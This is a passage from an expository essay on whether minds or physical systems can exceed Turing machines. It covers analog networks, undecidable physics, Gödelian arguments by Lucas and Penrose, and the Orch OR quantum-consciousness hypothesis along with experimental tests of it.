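This is much less significant than it sounds, since most real numbers are uncomputable and the particle's position is a real number chosen at random. Any finite record of its path is computable. The important question for thought is whether chance could help someone solve problems that a Turing machine cannot. Copeland has argued that a digital computer with an unlimited source of random digits would refute even the modest thesis. Shagrir disagrees because he does not think the computer *computes* the sequence it produces.

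Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that fair coin tosses do not extend what a machine can compute when each problem has a definite answer. If a machine with a coin answers each question of some kind correctly with probability greater than one half, an ordinary Turing machine can find the same answers without a coin. It simulates the first machine on every possible sequence of tosses, using longer and longer sequences, and adds up the probability of each answer. Once the total for one answer passes one half, that answer must be correct.

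A biased coin could provide uncomputable information if its probability of heads were an uncomputable number. The number's digits could encode whether particular programs halt, and somebody could estimate them from the proportion of heads. The extra power would come from the infinitely precise bias rather than from chance. But each extra binary digit takes about four times as many tosses, so estimating 20 digits takes roughly a trillion tosses.

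### Neural networks with infinitely precise weights

In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag found a similar source of computational power in artificial neural networks. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Networks whose weights are fractions can compute exactly what Turing machines can, but networks whose weights can be any real numbers can compute more, because a single weight can hold an infinite amount of information.

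Suppose the binary digits of one weight list the answers to the halting problem, with a 1 in place i if program i halts and a 0 if it does not. In a simplified version of the construction, the network doubles the weight's value and checks whether the result is at least 1. If so, the digit is 1 and the network subtracts 1 before doubling again. After i doublings it has the answer for program i. The logician Martin Davis objected that such a network gives back only the uncomputability that somebody put into its weights.

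Noise is a more serious problem, because every doubling also doubles any error. An error of one part in a thousand grows to about 1 after ten doublings, after which the digits are meaningless. Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that even arbitrarily small noise reduces such systems to the power of finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no tape. It can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s but, unlike a Turing machine, it cannot check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long string balance. Their model covers networks of noisy spiking neurons as well as artificial networks.

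Maass and Sontag later showed that common kinds of noise, such as Gaussian noise, reduce a network's computational power further. A network with such noise cannot even reliably determine whether an arbitrarily long string began with a 0, because the noise eventually erases its memory of the beginning.

These theorems apply to networks of a fixed size with nothing to write on. They do not imply that people are weaker than Turing machines, because a person with enough paper can check any number of brackets. But the theorems do make infinite precision a very unlikely source of extra power in the brain. In a neuron with a typical membrane capacitance of 100 picofarads, heat alone makes the voltage fluctuate by about 6 microvolts. The voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts, so at most about 14 of its binary digits could matter. Other kinds of noise in neurons are much larger.

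### Systems that a computer can simulate but not fully predict

Undecidable questions are much easier to find in physics than uncomputable behaviour. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore described a particle that acts as a universal Turing machine by bouncing between flat and curved mirrors inside a square. The particle's position represents the machine's state and the contents of its tape, and each round of bounces carries out one step. If the machine halts, the particle enters a particular region of the square.

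Since the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can determine for every starting position whether the particle will ever enter that region. Pitowsky emphasised that this remains true even if one knows the starting position exactly. A Turing machine can nevertheless calculate where the particle will be after any given number of rounds. A real device would be limited by how precisely the starting position can be known. Predicting the particle's position after k rounds to within half the width of the square requires knowing its starting position to within 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ of that width. If the square is a metre wide, 33 rounds require an accuracy finer than the width of an atom.

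In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf showed that a question physicists had wanted to answer, whether a material has a spectral gap, is undecidable. A material has a spectral gap if there is a definite jump in energy between its lowest energy level and the next one, and no gap if the possible energies continue upwards from the lowest level without a break. Whether there is a gap has important effects on the material's properties. The three researchers constructed an infinite family of two-dimensional lattices of atoms in which the interactions between atoms encode a program, and whether a lattice has a gap depends on whether its program halts. Therefore, no algorithm can take a description of the interactions and always determine whether there is a gap.

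A computer with enough time could calculate the energy levels of any particular finite lattice. But a growing lattice may seem to have no gap until it reaches some enormous size, when one suddenly appears, and no algorithm can always find that size. The three physicists admitted that their model was highly artificial. Copeland and Shagrir treat results like this as challenges to the super-bold thesis, which the argument about brains does not depend on.

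### The argument that the universe cannot be a simulation

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, draw a far stronger conclusion from undecidability. Their argument, in outline, is this:

1. If an algorithm could generate all of physics, a complete physical theory would be a consistent formal system with axioms that a machine could list, and it would be able to express arithmetic.
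2. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, the language of any such system contains true statements that the system cannot prove.
3. Some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. A simulation follows an algorithm, so it cannot reproduce facts that no algorithm can derive.
5. Therefore the universe cannot be a simulation.

Faizal and colleagues propose that nature also contains a non-algorithmic "truth predicate", which certifies truths the axioms cannot prove. They cite the spectral gap and other undecidable problems in physics as evidence.

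Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that step 4 confuses what one can prove about a system with what the system can do. The Game of Life can imitate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. An ordinary computer can still run the game, because it can work out each grid from the one before without first determining whether the pattern will settle down. To show that a simulation is impossible, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process whose next state depends on the answer to an undecidable question, and there is no evidence of one.

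Redden's objection to step 4 seems decisive. He also claims that the Church-Turing thesis prevents anyone from building a hypercomputer, which weakens his case slightly because the original thesis is only about what clerks can calculate. The objection does not depend on that claim.

Step 3 is also doubtful. Gödel's theorem guarantees that some truths about whole numbers are unprovable, but Faizal and colleagues give no proof that any of them describe black holes. They appeal to a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin about complexity, which he measures by the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. They take the theorem to mean that a formal system cannot decide any statement whose complexity is above a certain limit. Chaitin actually showed that the system cannot prove that any particular *string* has a complexity above a certain limit. It can easily prove some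 very complex statements, for instance that an enormous number with patternless digits equals itself.

In *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, a sympathetic comment, Khan (2025) suggested that the group clarify what it meant by non-algorithmic understanding, to avoid seeming to put humans at the centre. The group answered in *Reply to "Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything"* (2026) that the non-algorithmic truths exist in nature itself, independently of human consciousness. It therefore sets aside objections based on the possible inconsistency of human reasoning, because it holds that nature cannot be inconsistent.

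That answer does not rebut Redden, because the Game of Life is also consistent, yet a simple algorithm generates all of it. It also makes the argument less relevant to human thought. Even if nature contained non-algorithmic truths, that alone would be no reason to think neurons used them.

### Whether anyone has observed hypercomputation

Nobody has observed a physical process, in a nervous system or anywhere else, that computes something no Turing machine can. Such a process would be hard to recognise. If a device seemed to solve the halting problem, nobody could confirm its "never halts" answers just by running the programs, and a Turing machine with a built-in list of answers could produce any finite set of correct ones.

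A long run of correct answers to difficult questions would still be strong evidence, especially if a well-tested physical theory explained how the device produced them. People do not have such a record. A program of only a few lines can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. Christian Goldbach asked in 1742 whether such a number exists, and generations of mathematicians failed to work out whether that program would ever halt.

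## Gödel's theorem and the claim that mathematicians exceed every machine

Generations of mathematicians have failed to answer Goldbach's question, which suggests that mathematicians cannot simply see whether a program halts. Some philosophers and mathematicians nevertheless argue, from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, that people can do something in mathematics that no machine can. For any machine that proves statements of arithmetic and never contradicts itself, there is a true statement that it cannot prove. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can apparently see that the statement is true, and if so, mechanism is false.

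### The incompleteness theorems

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems. A formal system has a precise language, axioms, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences, all exact enough for a machine to check whether a string of symbols is a proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language.

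For every formal system, there is a Turing machine that goes through all possible strings of symbols, picks out the proofs and prints what they prove. Conversely, if a machine prints mathematical statements, there is a formal system whose theorems are those statements and their logical consequences. A limit on formal systems is therefore also a limit on such machines.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, much as Turing later numbered his machines. The claim that a certain proof exists in a system F then becomes a claim about whole numbers, which F can express if it includes enough arithmetic. He also needed a sentence that refers to itself, which takes three steps:

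1. Write a formula with a blank in it: "F has no proof of the sentence that results from filling the blank in formula number __ with that formula's own number."
2. This formula has a number too. Call it n.
3. Fill the blank with n. The result is the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F) for short: "F has no proof of the sentence that results from filling the blank in formula number n with that formula's own number."

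Filling the blank in formula n with n gives G(F), so G(F) is true if and only if F cannot prove it.

Suppose F proves G(F). Then a proof exists, and because F can verify any given proof, F also proves that there is one. That contradicts G(F), so F is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true. The first incompleteness theorem also states that F cannot prove the negation of G(F), given an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, points out that the case against machines needs only the first half of the theorem, that a consistent F cannot prove G(F).

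The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph is elementary enough to carry out inside F, so F proves that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G(F), which it cannot do.

Like Goldbach's conjecture, G(F) is equivalent to the claim that a certain program will never halt. For G(F), the program searches F's proofs for a contradiction. G(F) may still be provable in a stronger system. Anyone can add it to F as a new axiom, though the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, describes a natural series of increasingly strong systems, beginning with Peano Arithmetic, in which each proves the consistency of the one before.

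### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas gave the best-known argument from this theorem to a conclusion about minds. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. Someone could write these down as axioms and rules, so the statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system.
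2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of her mind.
5. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so mechanism is false.

An obvious response is to build a machine that has the first machine's Gödel sentence as an axiom. Lucas replies that this is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. One could also give the machine a rule for adding Gödel sentences forever, but the rule becomes part of the system, and the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence too.

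Turing had anticipated an argument of this kind in 1950. He remarked that people often give wrong answers too, and that anyone who outdoes a machine in this way has beaten only that machine, while another could answer the question. Lucas accepts that machines may be better than people in nearly every respect, and claims only that minds and machines differ. He compares the debate to a game in which the mechanist must name one definite machine and Lucas must then find one thing it cannot do.

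### Knowing that the system is consistent

Most critics reject premise 3. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the main objection when Lucas first tried the argument on him. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional too. To do better than F, a person must know that F is consistent, and the theorem gives no way to find that out.

Telling whether a formal system is consistent can be extremely hard. One example is Peano Arithmetic with Goldbach's conjecture added as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, a calculation in Peano Arithmetic can verify this, and the system is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. So anyone who could tell whether this system is consistent could settle Goldbach's conjecture. Koellner makes the same point with the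 Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Institute has offered a million dollars. He adds that assuming people can always recognise consistency means assuming from the outset that they can do something no machine can.

Lucas answers with a dilemma, which he restates in a 1996 talk published as Lucas (2003), *The Gödelian Argument*. He asks the mechanist whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and could also prove that 0 = 1, so it is not a plausible model of a mind. If it cannot, it is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and its Gödel sentence is therefore true.

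The logic is correct, but all the information comes from the mechanist. He can know that his machine cannot prove its Gödel sentence only if he already knows that the machine is consistent, and he can reasonably answer that he does not know this. If he did know and told the machine, it could draw the same conclusion as Lucas. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) similarly argues that a system can learn from any outside source that it is consistent without contradicting Gödel, who ruled out only its proving this from its own resources.

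Lucas also cites Gerhard Gentzen's proof that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which uses a principle from outside Peano Arithmetic. The proof shows that people can recognise the consistency of some systems. But a system that captured everything a mathematician can prove would already include Gentzen's principle, and she would have nothing outside the system to use in proving it consistent.

### Machines that make mistakes

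Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything at all.

That reply works against an inconsistency that is easy to find, but a contradiction doesn't lead people to assert absurdities until someone derives it. Gottlob Frege, for example, built his foundations of arithmetic on principles about sets that turned out to be inconsistent, and he did not go on to assert that 0 = 1. Lucas admits that even arithmetic might contain an undiscovered contradiction, and says that mathematicians would revise their principles if they found one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* mentions another possibility, that people reason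 by a "paraconsistent" logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

Turing thought fallibility mattered for a different reason. In a 1947 lecture excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem limits machines that never retract a statement. Lucas holds that the theorem also applies to a fallible machine that corrects itself, because the machine would still follow definite rules for accepting and dropping statements.

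A simple example suggests that Lucas is wrong about this. A machine could go through every statement of Goldbach's type, meaning every claim that some search will never succeed. It accepts each statement at first, runs the search, and withdraws the statement if the search succeeds. It eventually withdraws every false statement and never withdraws a true one, so it ends up accepting exactly the true ones, including the Gödel sentence of every consistent system. However, it has no way to determine which of its acceptances are final. This machine is a poor model of a mathematician, since it accepts statements without proof. But Gödel's theorem does not limit which statements it ends up accepting, and human mathematicians have no guarantee that their opinions are final either.

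### Not knowing which machine one is

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that even if people are consistent, they might be machines whose programs they cannot identify. To use Gödel's method against a system, a person needs an exact description of it and must understand it well enough to recognise that it is consistent. A description of a human mind might be far too complicated for that.

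Lucas answers that he could have help from computers and from all the world's mathematicians, and that if he is a machine, it must in principle be possible to know which one. Computers could construct the Gödel sentence, however long the description was. But doing so would not show that the system was consistent, which Lucas needs to know.

At a later stage, Lucas also relies on human ingenuity to name infinite "ordinal" numbers. These names are needed to label the rounds when one keeps adding Gödel sentences to a system beyond any finite number of rounds. No algorithm produces all the names required, but Lucas is confident that people can always invent new ones. Feferman reports Turing's 1939 discovery that a process of this kind, which adds statements of consistency, can prove every true statement of Goldbach's type. But this depends on choosing the right names, and in Turing's construction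 choosing the right name for a statement is as hard as finding out whether the statement is true. Lucas's confidence that people can always do this assumes the superiority to machines that he wants to prove.

C. H. Whiteley, another philosopher, pointed out in 1962 that people seem to have Gödel sentences too. One is "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Other people can see that it is true, because Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but few would conclude that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

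### Penrose's first argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He applies it to what mathematicians as a community could establish in principle, and he puts it in terms of programs that never halt. His version runs like this:

1. Suppose that an algorithm A captures every method by which mathematicians can establish that a program never halts. Given a program and an input, A halts only if that program never halts on that input.
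2. Use A only in cases where the input is the program's own number. A then works from a single number, so this restricted use of A is itself a program. Call its number k.
3. Run program k on the number k. By definition, this is A trying to establish that program k never halts on input k.
4. If this computation halted, A would have certified that it never halts. Since A makes no such mistakes, the computation never halts.
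5. So mathematicians have established that program k never halts on input k, and A has not. Therefore A does not capture all their methods.

Step 5 works only if the mathematicians know that A is sound. An algorithm or system is sound if it yields only truths. Penrose therefore concludes only that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find mathematical truths. Chalmers agrees but doesn't think this threatens artificial intelligence, because people might use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

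Penrose argues that if a formal system captured human mathematical reasoning, people would see that its axioms were true and its rules valid, since they would hardly rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain is not a list of axioms and rules. A mathematical procedure can turn it into one, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could tell by looking at them whether they were valid.

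In his reply to critics, Penrose (1996) concedes that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible but finds it far-fetched, because it would have to deal correctly with questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions played no part in the survival of early humans. He thinks natural selection favoured a general ability to understand. That seems plausible, but a mechanist can say the same, since the evolutionary argument doesn't show that such an ability is uncomputable.

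The logician Feferman was convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he found that Penrose's argument did nothing to support this view. He listed several technical errors in Penrose's book, most of which concern a stronger form of consistency that the argument does not need. Penrose accepted the corrections, and both men agreed that these did not affect his main case. Feferman's deeper objection was that Penrose ties knowing that a system is consistent to seeing that all its axioms are true. Logicians can often show that one system is consistent if a more trustworthy one is, without settling whether the infinite sets described by the first system really exist.

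### Penrose's new argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which most reviewers missed and Chalmers thought much more interesting. It does not require anyone to examine a system and recognise it as sound. An idealised mathematician considers some formal system F, and "I am F" is short for "F captures everything that I can prove". She reasons:

1. Suppose that I am F. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
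2. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On my supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is also sound.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. I have now proved, without knowing whether I am F, that *if* I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. If I am F, then F can prove whatever I can, including the conditional in step 4. Since F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, F′ can then prove its own Gödel sentence.
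6. This contradicts step 3, so I am not F. The same goes for any other formal system.

Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this, but he traced the contradiction to the assumption in step 1 that she knows her own methods are sound. He showed that a similar assumption, that she knows she is consistent, leads to a contradiction even if F is never mentioned. The contradiction arises with the sentence S, "I do not believe S." If she believed S, she would notice that she believed it, and so she would have contradictory beliefs. She knows that she is consistent, so she concludes that she does not believe S. But that is what S states, so she now believes S and is inconsistent. This reasoning applies equally to a mind that no machine could match, so the contradiction is no evidence against mechanism.

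In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern finds that the argument needs two principles about human provability: whatever people can prove is true, and people can prove whatever the argument establishes. The logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that these principles contradict each other when they apply to all sentences. Stern credits Chalmers and the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, among others, with noticing that this undermines Penrose's argument.

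Penrose replied that paradoxes of this kind arise only for unrestricted beliefs. He would have the mathematician claim soundness only for statements that a particular computation never halts. This removes the paradox, because S is not such a statement. But neither is "I am F", nor the conditional in step 4. Stern considers a looser restriction, to statements of arithmetic, and finds that even this invalidates steps Penrose needs, namely the move from F to F′ and the claim that the mathematician can prove the conditional.

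### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion, in a lecture that he gave in December 1951. Either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems of a certain simple kind that no human proof could ever solve. Both might be true. His argument is short:

1. Suppose that some machine's output is exactly the set of statements that people can prove in principle.
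2. Everything that people can prove in principle is true, so the corresponding formal system is consistent.
3. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a true statement that the system cannot prove.
4. The system proves everything that people can prove, so people cannot prove this statement either. They also cannot prove its negation, which is false.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical truth is beyond human reason, but he did not claim to have proved either. He thought that a proof about the mind would first require solving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. He argued that the other option, that some truths are beyond all human proof, would mean that mathematics is not merely a human creation, because creators know everything about what they create.

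Koellner tests all this in a formal system called EAT, which combines arithmetic with standard principles about truth and four principles about what an idealised mind can prove. The mind can prove every truth of pure logic. It can prove whatever follows from things that it can prove. It proves only truths. And if it can prove something, it can prove that it can. The logician William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of this system. Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson also worked out which versions of mechanism are compatible with it:

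| Claim | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine matches the idealised mind | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The idealised mind can prove that some machine matches it | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the idealised mind can prove matches it | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims are easy to confuse. Somebody can know that one ticket in a lottery will win without knowing which one. Koellner suggests that the early anti-mechanists made a mistake of this sort when they took an argument that people could not know which machine they were for an argument that people were not machines.

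EAT cannot express Penrose's new argument, which needs a notion of truth that also applies to sentences about truth. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) therefore uses a richer system, DTK. Gödel's disjunction is still provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid, and neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted there. Strengthening the principles about provability does not change this, and Koellner gives reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth would not help. Stern found a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but rejects the resulting argument as implausible because it exploits a pathological feature of the theory.

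These results do not rule out every argument from Gödel's theorem. Someone could add a new premise about the mind, but it would have to go beyond the principles in these systems, which already assume a great deal in the anti-mechanist's favour. For example, the idealised mind can prove every truth of logic, even though most of these truths contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner accepts this idealisation only for the sake of argument and says he is sceptical of the terms of the whole debate. Stern doubts that anything interesting and coherent can be said about what is humanly provable in principle.

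The arguments need the idealisation, because a lookup table could reproduce everything a real mathematician writes in her lifetime. Lucas replies to this kind of objection that he is interested in what a person could do, not only in what she does. But what she could do with unlimited time, memory and paper depends on what kind of thing her brain is, which is the question in dispute.

### What mathematicians have actually proved

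The theorems mathematicians have proved provide little evidence of uncomputable abilities. Nearly all follow from the standard axioms of set theory, so a machine that listed every proof from those axioms would eventually reach them. This would take absurdly long, and Feferman observed that nobody does mathematics that way. Mathematicians find proofs through a mixture of heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, for which there are no general rules. Feferman agreed with Penrose that this requires understanding, and thought machines could not share it.

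That is a claim about how mathematicians actually work, so a machine that regularly found deep new proofs would cast doubt on it, though one could still deny that the machine understood the proofs. Such a machine would not affect Lucas's argument, since he allowed in 1961 that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect. It would not refute Penrose's conclusion about the ideal mathematician either, because that conclusion concerns everything she could prove in principle, which no finite list of theorems can settle.

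## The proposal that quantum events in neurons are uncomputable

Penrose concluded from Gödel's theorem that mathematical understanding is uncomputable, but he also wants a fully physical account of the mind. He therefore needs a process in the brain that no Turing machine can simulate. Known physics does not provide one, so he turned to the "collapse" of a superposition, where he thinks quantum theory is incomplete. In the 1990s he and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, developed a theory of where in the brain this kind of collapse might happen. They call it orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, where "reduction" is another word for collapse.

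### Superposition, collapse and gravity

A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of two states, such as being here and being there. An undisturbed superposition changes smoothly, following an equation that a computer can solve. But anyone who measures the object's position finds it in one place, and textbook quantum mechanics gives only the probability of each result.

Physicists disagree about whether collapse is a real event. Penrose thinks that it is and that gravity causes it. A mass curves the spacetime around it, so a mass in two places at once puts spacetime into a superposition of two different shapes. Penrose argued that the passage of time is not well defined across both shapes. He concluded that the superposition is unstable and falls into one state or the other, whether or not anyone measures it. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso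 Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, give the formula for how long this takes, which the physicist Lajos Diósi reached by a different route:

τ = ħ / E, where E = (G/2) ∬ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′

Here τ is the typical collapse time, G is the gravitational constant, and δρ(r) is the difference in density at point r between the two arrangements of matter. E is a gravitational energy that measures how much the two arrangements differ. A larger mass has a larger E and collapses sooner. By this formula, a single electron could stay in superposition longer than the age of the universe.

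### From microtubules to uncomputable thought

Penrose and Hameroff think that the important collapses happen in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and transport materials. The wall of a microtubule is made of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, which can change shape slightly. In Orch OR, many tubulins enter a joint superposition of two shapes, in which each atomic nucleus shifts by about its own width, a few millionths of a nanometre. The tubulins work together as a quantum computer until they reach the gravitational threshold and the superposition collapses. Each collapse is a moment of conscious experience.

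Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, estimate that a billion tubulins would collapse after half a second. Twice as many would take half as long. For thought to be uncomputable in the way that Penrose suggests, five things must be true:

1. Superpositions of tubulins last long enough in warm, wet tissue to reach the threshold.
2. Gravity makes them collapse.
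3. The collapses affect what neurons do.
4. No Turing machine can simulate how the collapses turn out, even statistically.
5. Human thought depends on this uncomputable element.

Nearly all the experiments concern the first three claims, which could be true of a computable brain. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) mentions evidence that quantum effects help plants capture light and birds sense magnetic fields. It also suggests that quantum mechanisms in the brain might imply abilities beyond those of classical Turing machines. But a Turing machine can simulate known quantum effects if it has enough time, so these effects could make a brain faster without making it uncomputable.

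### How long a superposition could last

Ions and water molecules constantly collide with everything in a cell. A collision can carry away information about which of two states an object is in, and the object then behaves as if it were in only one of them. Physicists call this decoherence. Orch OR requires the tubulins to remain free of decoherence until gravity makes them collapse into one state.

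Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions would then be both inside and outside the cell, and a collision with any of them could reveal whether the neuron was firing. He also considered a microtubule in which an electrical "kink", a boundary between two oppositely polarised stretches, is in two places at once. In both cases he found that decoherence would be more than ten billion times faster than thought or speech, which take between a hundredth of a second and a second.

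Hagan and colleagues agree that neurons do not stay in superposition, but reply that Orch OR never required this and does not include Tegmark's kink. The kink is in two places at least 24 nanometres apart, whereas the nuclei in Orch OR shift by roughly a ten-millionth of that distance. Hagan and colleagues put the smaller distance into Tegmark's formula, treated tubulin as a dipole rather than a net charge, and accounted for the surrounding fluid weakening electrical forces. They also suggest that a gel of the protein actin could shield microtubules while they compute, then liquefy to let the microtubules communicate with the rest of the cell.

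| Estimate | What is in superposition | How long it lasts, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Tegmark | An electrical kink in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
| Hagan and colleagues | The shape of tubulin | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues | The same, with shielding by gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The objection about the kink is fair, but the corrected decoherence times are probably too long. They are based on the dipole moment of tubulin and the distance to one nearby ion, whereas Orch OR needs a billion or more tubulins in one joint superposition. A disturbance to any one tubulin could reveal the state of the rest, so the superposition should decohere much sooner. The proposed shielding might prevent this, but it hasn't been measured. A later recalculation, *Quantum Models of Mind*, gives much shorter times for microtubules, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁶ seconds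 depending on the model.

Hagan and colleagues also point out that Tegmark's formula implies that superpositions decohere faster as the temperature falls towards absolute zero, whereas physicists observe the opposite. They acknowledge that their corrected version has the same flaw. The formula is therefore doubtful evidence for either side, but its flaw does not explain how a superposition of a billion proteins could survive at body temperature.

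Since 2014, Penrose and Hameroff have also considered much faster collapses, after about a ten-millionth of a second. Ma and Wang report that this requires a superposition of around 10¹⁵ tubulin proteins, one in every ten thousand in the brain, which is far more than a slower collapse would need.

Ma and Wang also describe experiments on microtubules outside living brains. In 2023, Kalra and colleagues found that energy from light spreads about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule, farther than ordinary hopping between molecules easily explains. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, two anaesthetics reduced the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. These may well be quantum effects. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin unit, and the experiments involved electrons excited by light, whereas Orch OR requires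 whole proteins to be in two shapes at once.

### The search for gravitational collapse

Physicists could test Penrose's formula directly by putting a small object into a superposition and checking whether it collapses when the formula predicts. Penrose and three other physicists proposed doing this with a tiny mirror, but heat and other disturbances still make the experiment too difficult.

Diósi, unlike Penrose, wrote an equation for the collapse process itself, which makes an indirect test possible. In his version, collapse is random and constantly jostles every particle slightly, which makes charged particles give off faint radiation. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for this radiation with a germanium detector at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead blocks nearly all cosmic rays.

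The predicted radiation depends on R₀, the distance over which the theory spreads each particle's mass. Some spreading is necessary because a mass concentrated at a point would make E infinite and collapse instantaneous. Penrose suggested using a nucleus's actual quantum spread, which was about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in the detector's cold germanium. The radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³, and with this value the experiment should have recorded about 140,000 events from collapse in 62 days. It recorded 576 events in total, whereas Donadi and colleagues expected 506 from ordinary background radiation. They concluded that R₀ must be at least eleven times Penrose's value. Data from XENONnT, a dark matter detector, have since raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

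Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and others from the Gran Sasso team, stress that the experiment ruled out only Diósi's equation combined with Penrose's value for R₀. Penrose has not proposed an equation for the collapse, so his theory does not predict any radiation. They write that his collapse time on its own "was not tested at all".

The result is still a problem for Orch OR. If Diósi's equation is right, each nucleus's mass is spread over a distance about 100,000 times the width of the nucleus, so shifting the nucleus by its own width hardly changes the distribution of mass. E is then more than a trillion times smaller than Orch OR assumes, and a billion tubulins would take over ten thousand years to collapse instead of half a second. Penrose and Hameroff therefore need a different equation for collapse, and nobody has yet supplied one.

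### Anaesthetics and microtubules

Orch OR attributes consciousness to microtubules, so its supporters expect anaesthetics to work by disturbing them. They also predict that a drug that stabilises microtubules will make an animal harder to anaesthetise. Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College tested this prediction in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They gave eight male rats the anaesthetic isoflurane repeatedly, before and after an injection of the stabiliser epothilone B, and measured how long each rat took to lose the reflex of turning over when placed on its back. The researchers taking the measurements did not know which injections contained the drug.

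After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight took longer. The standardised effect size was 1.9, which is very large, but eight animals are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

The main weakness is that every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so the rats might have grown used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But in four other rats that never received the drug, the time also rose by 69 seconds between early and late sessions, although this took about 70 days. When Khan and colleagues left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the drug's effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, and tolerance of 40 seconds could explain almost any effect in that range. A group given dummy injections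 on the same schedule would have been a much better control.

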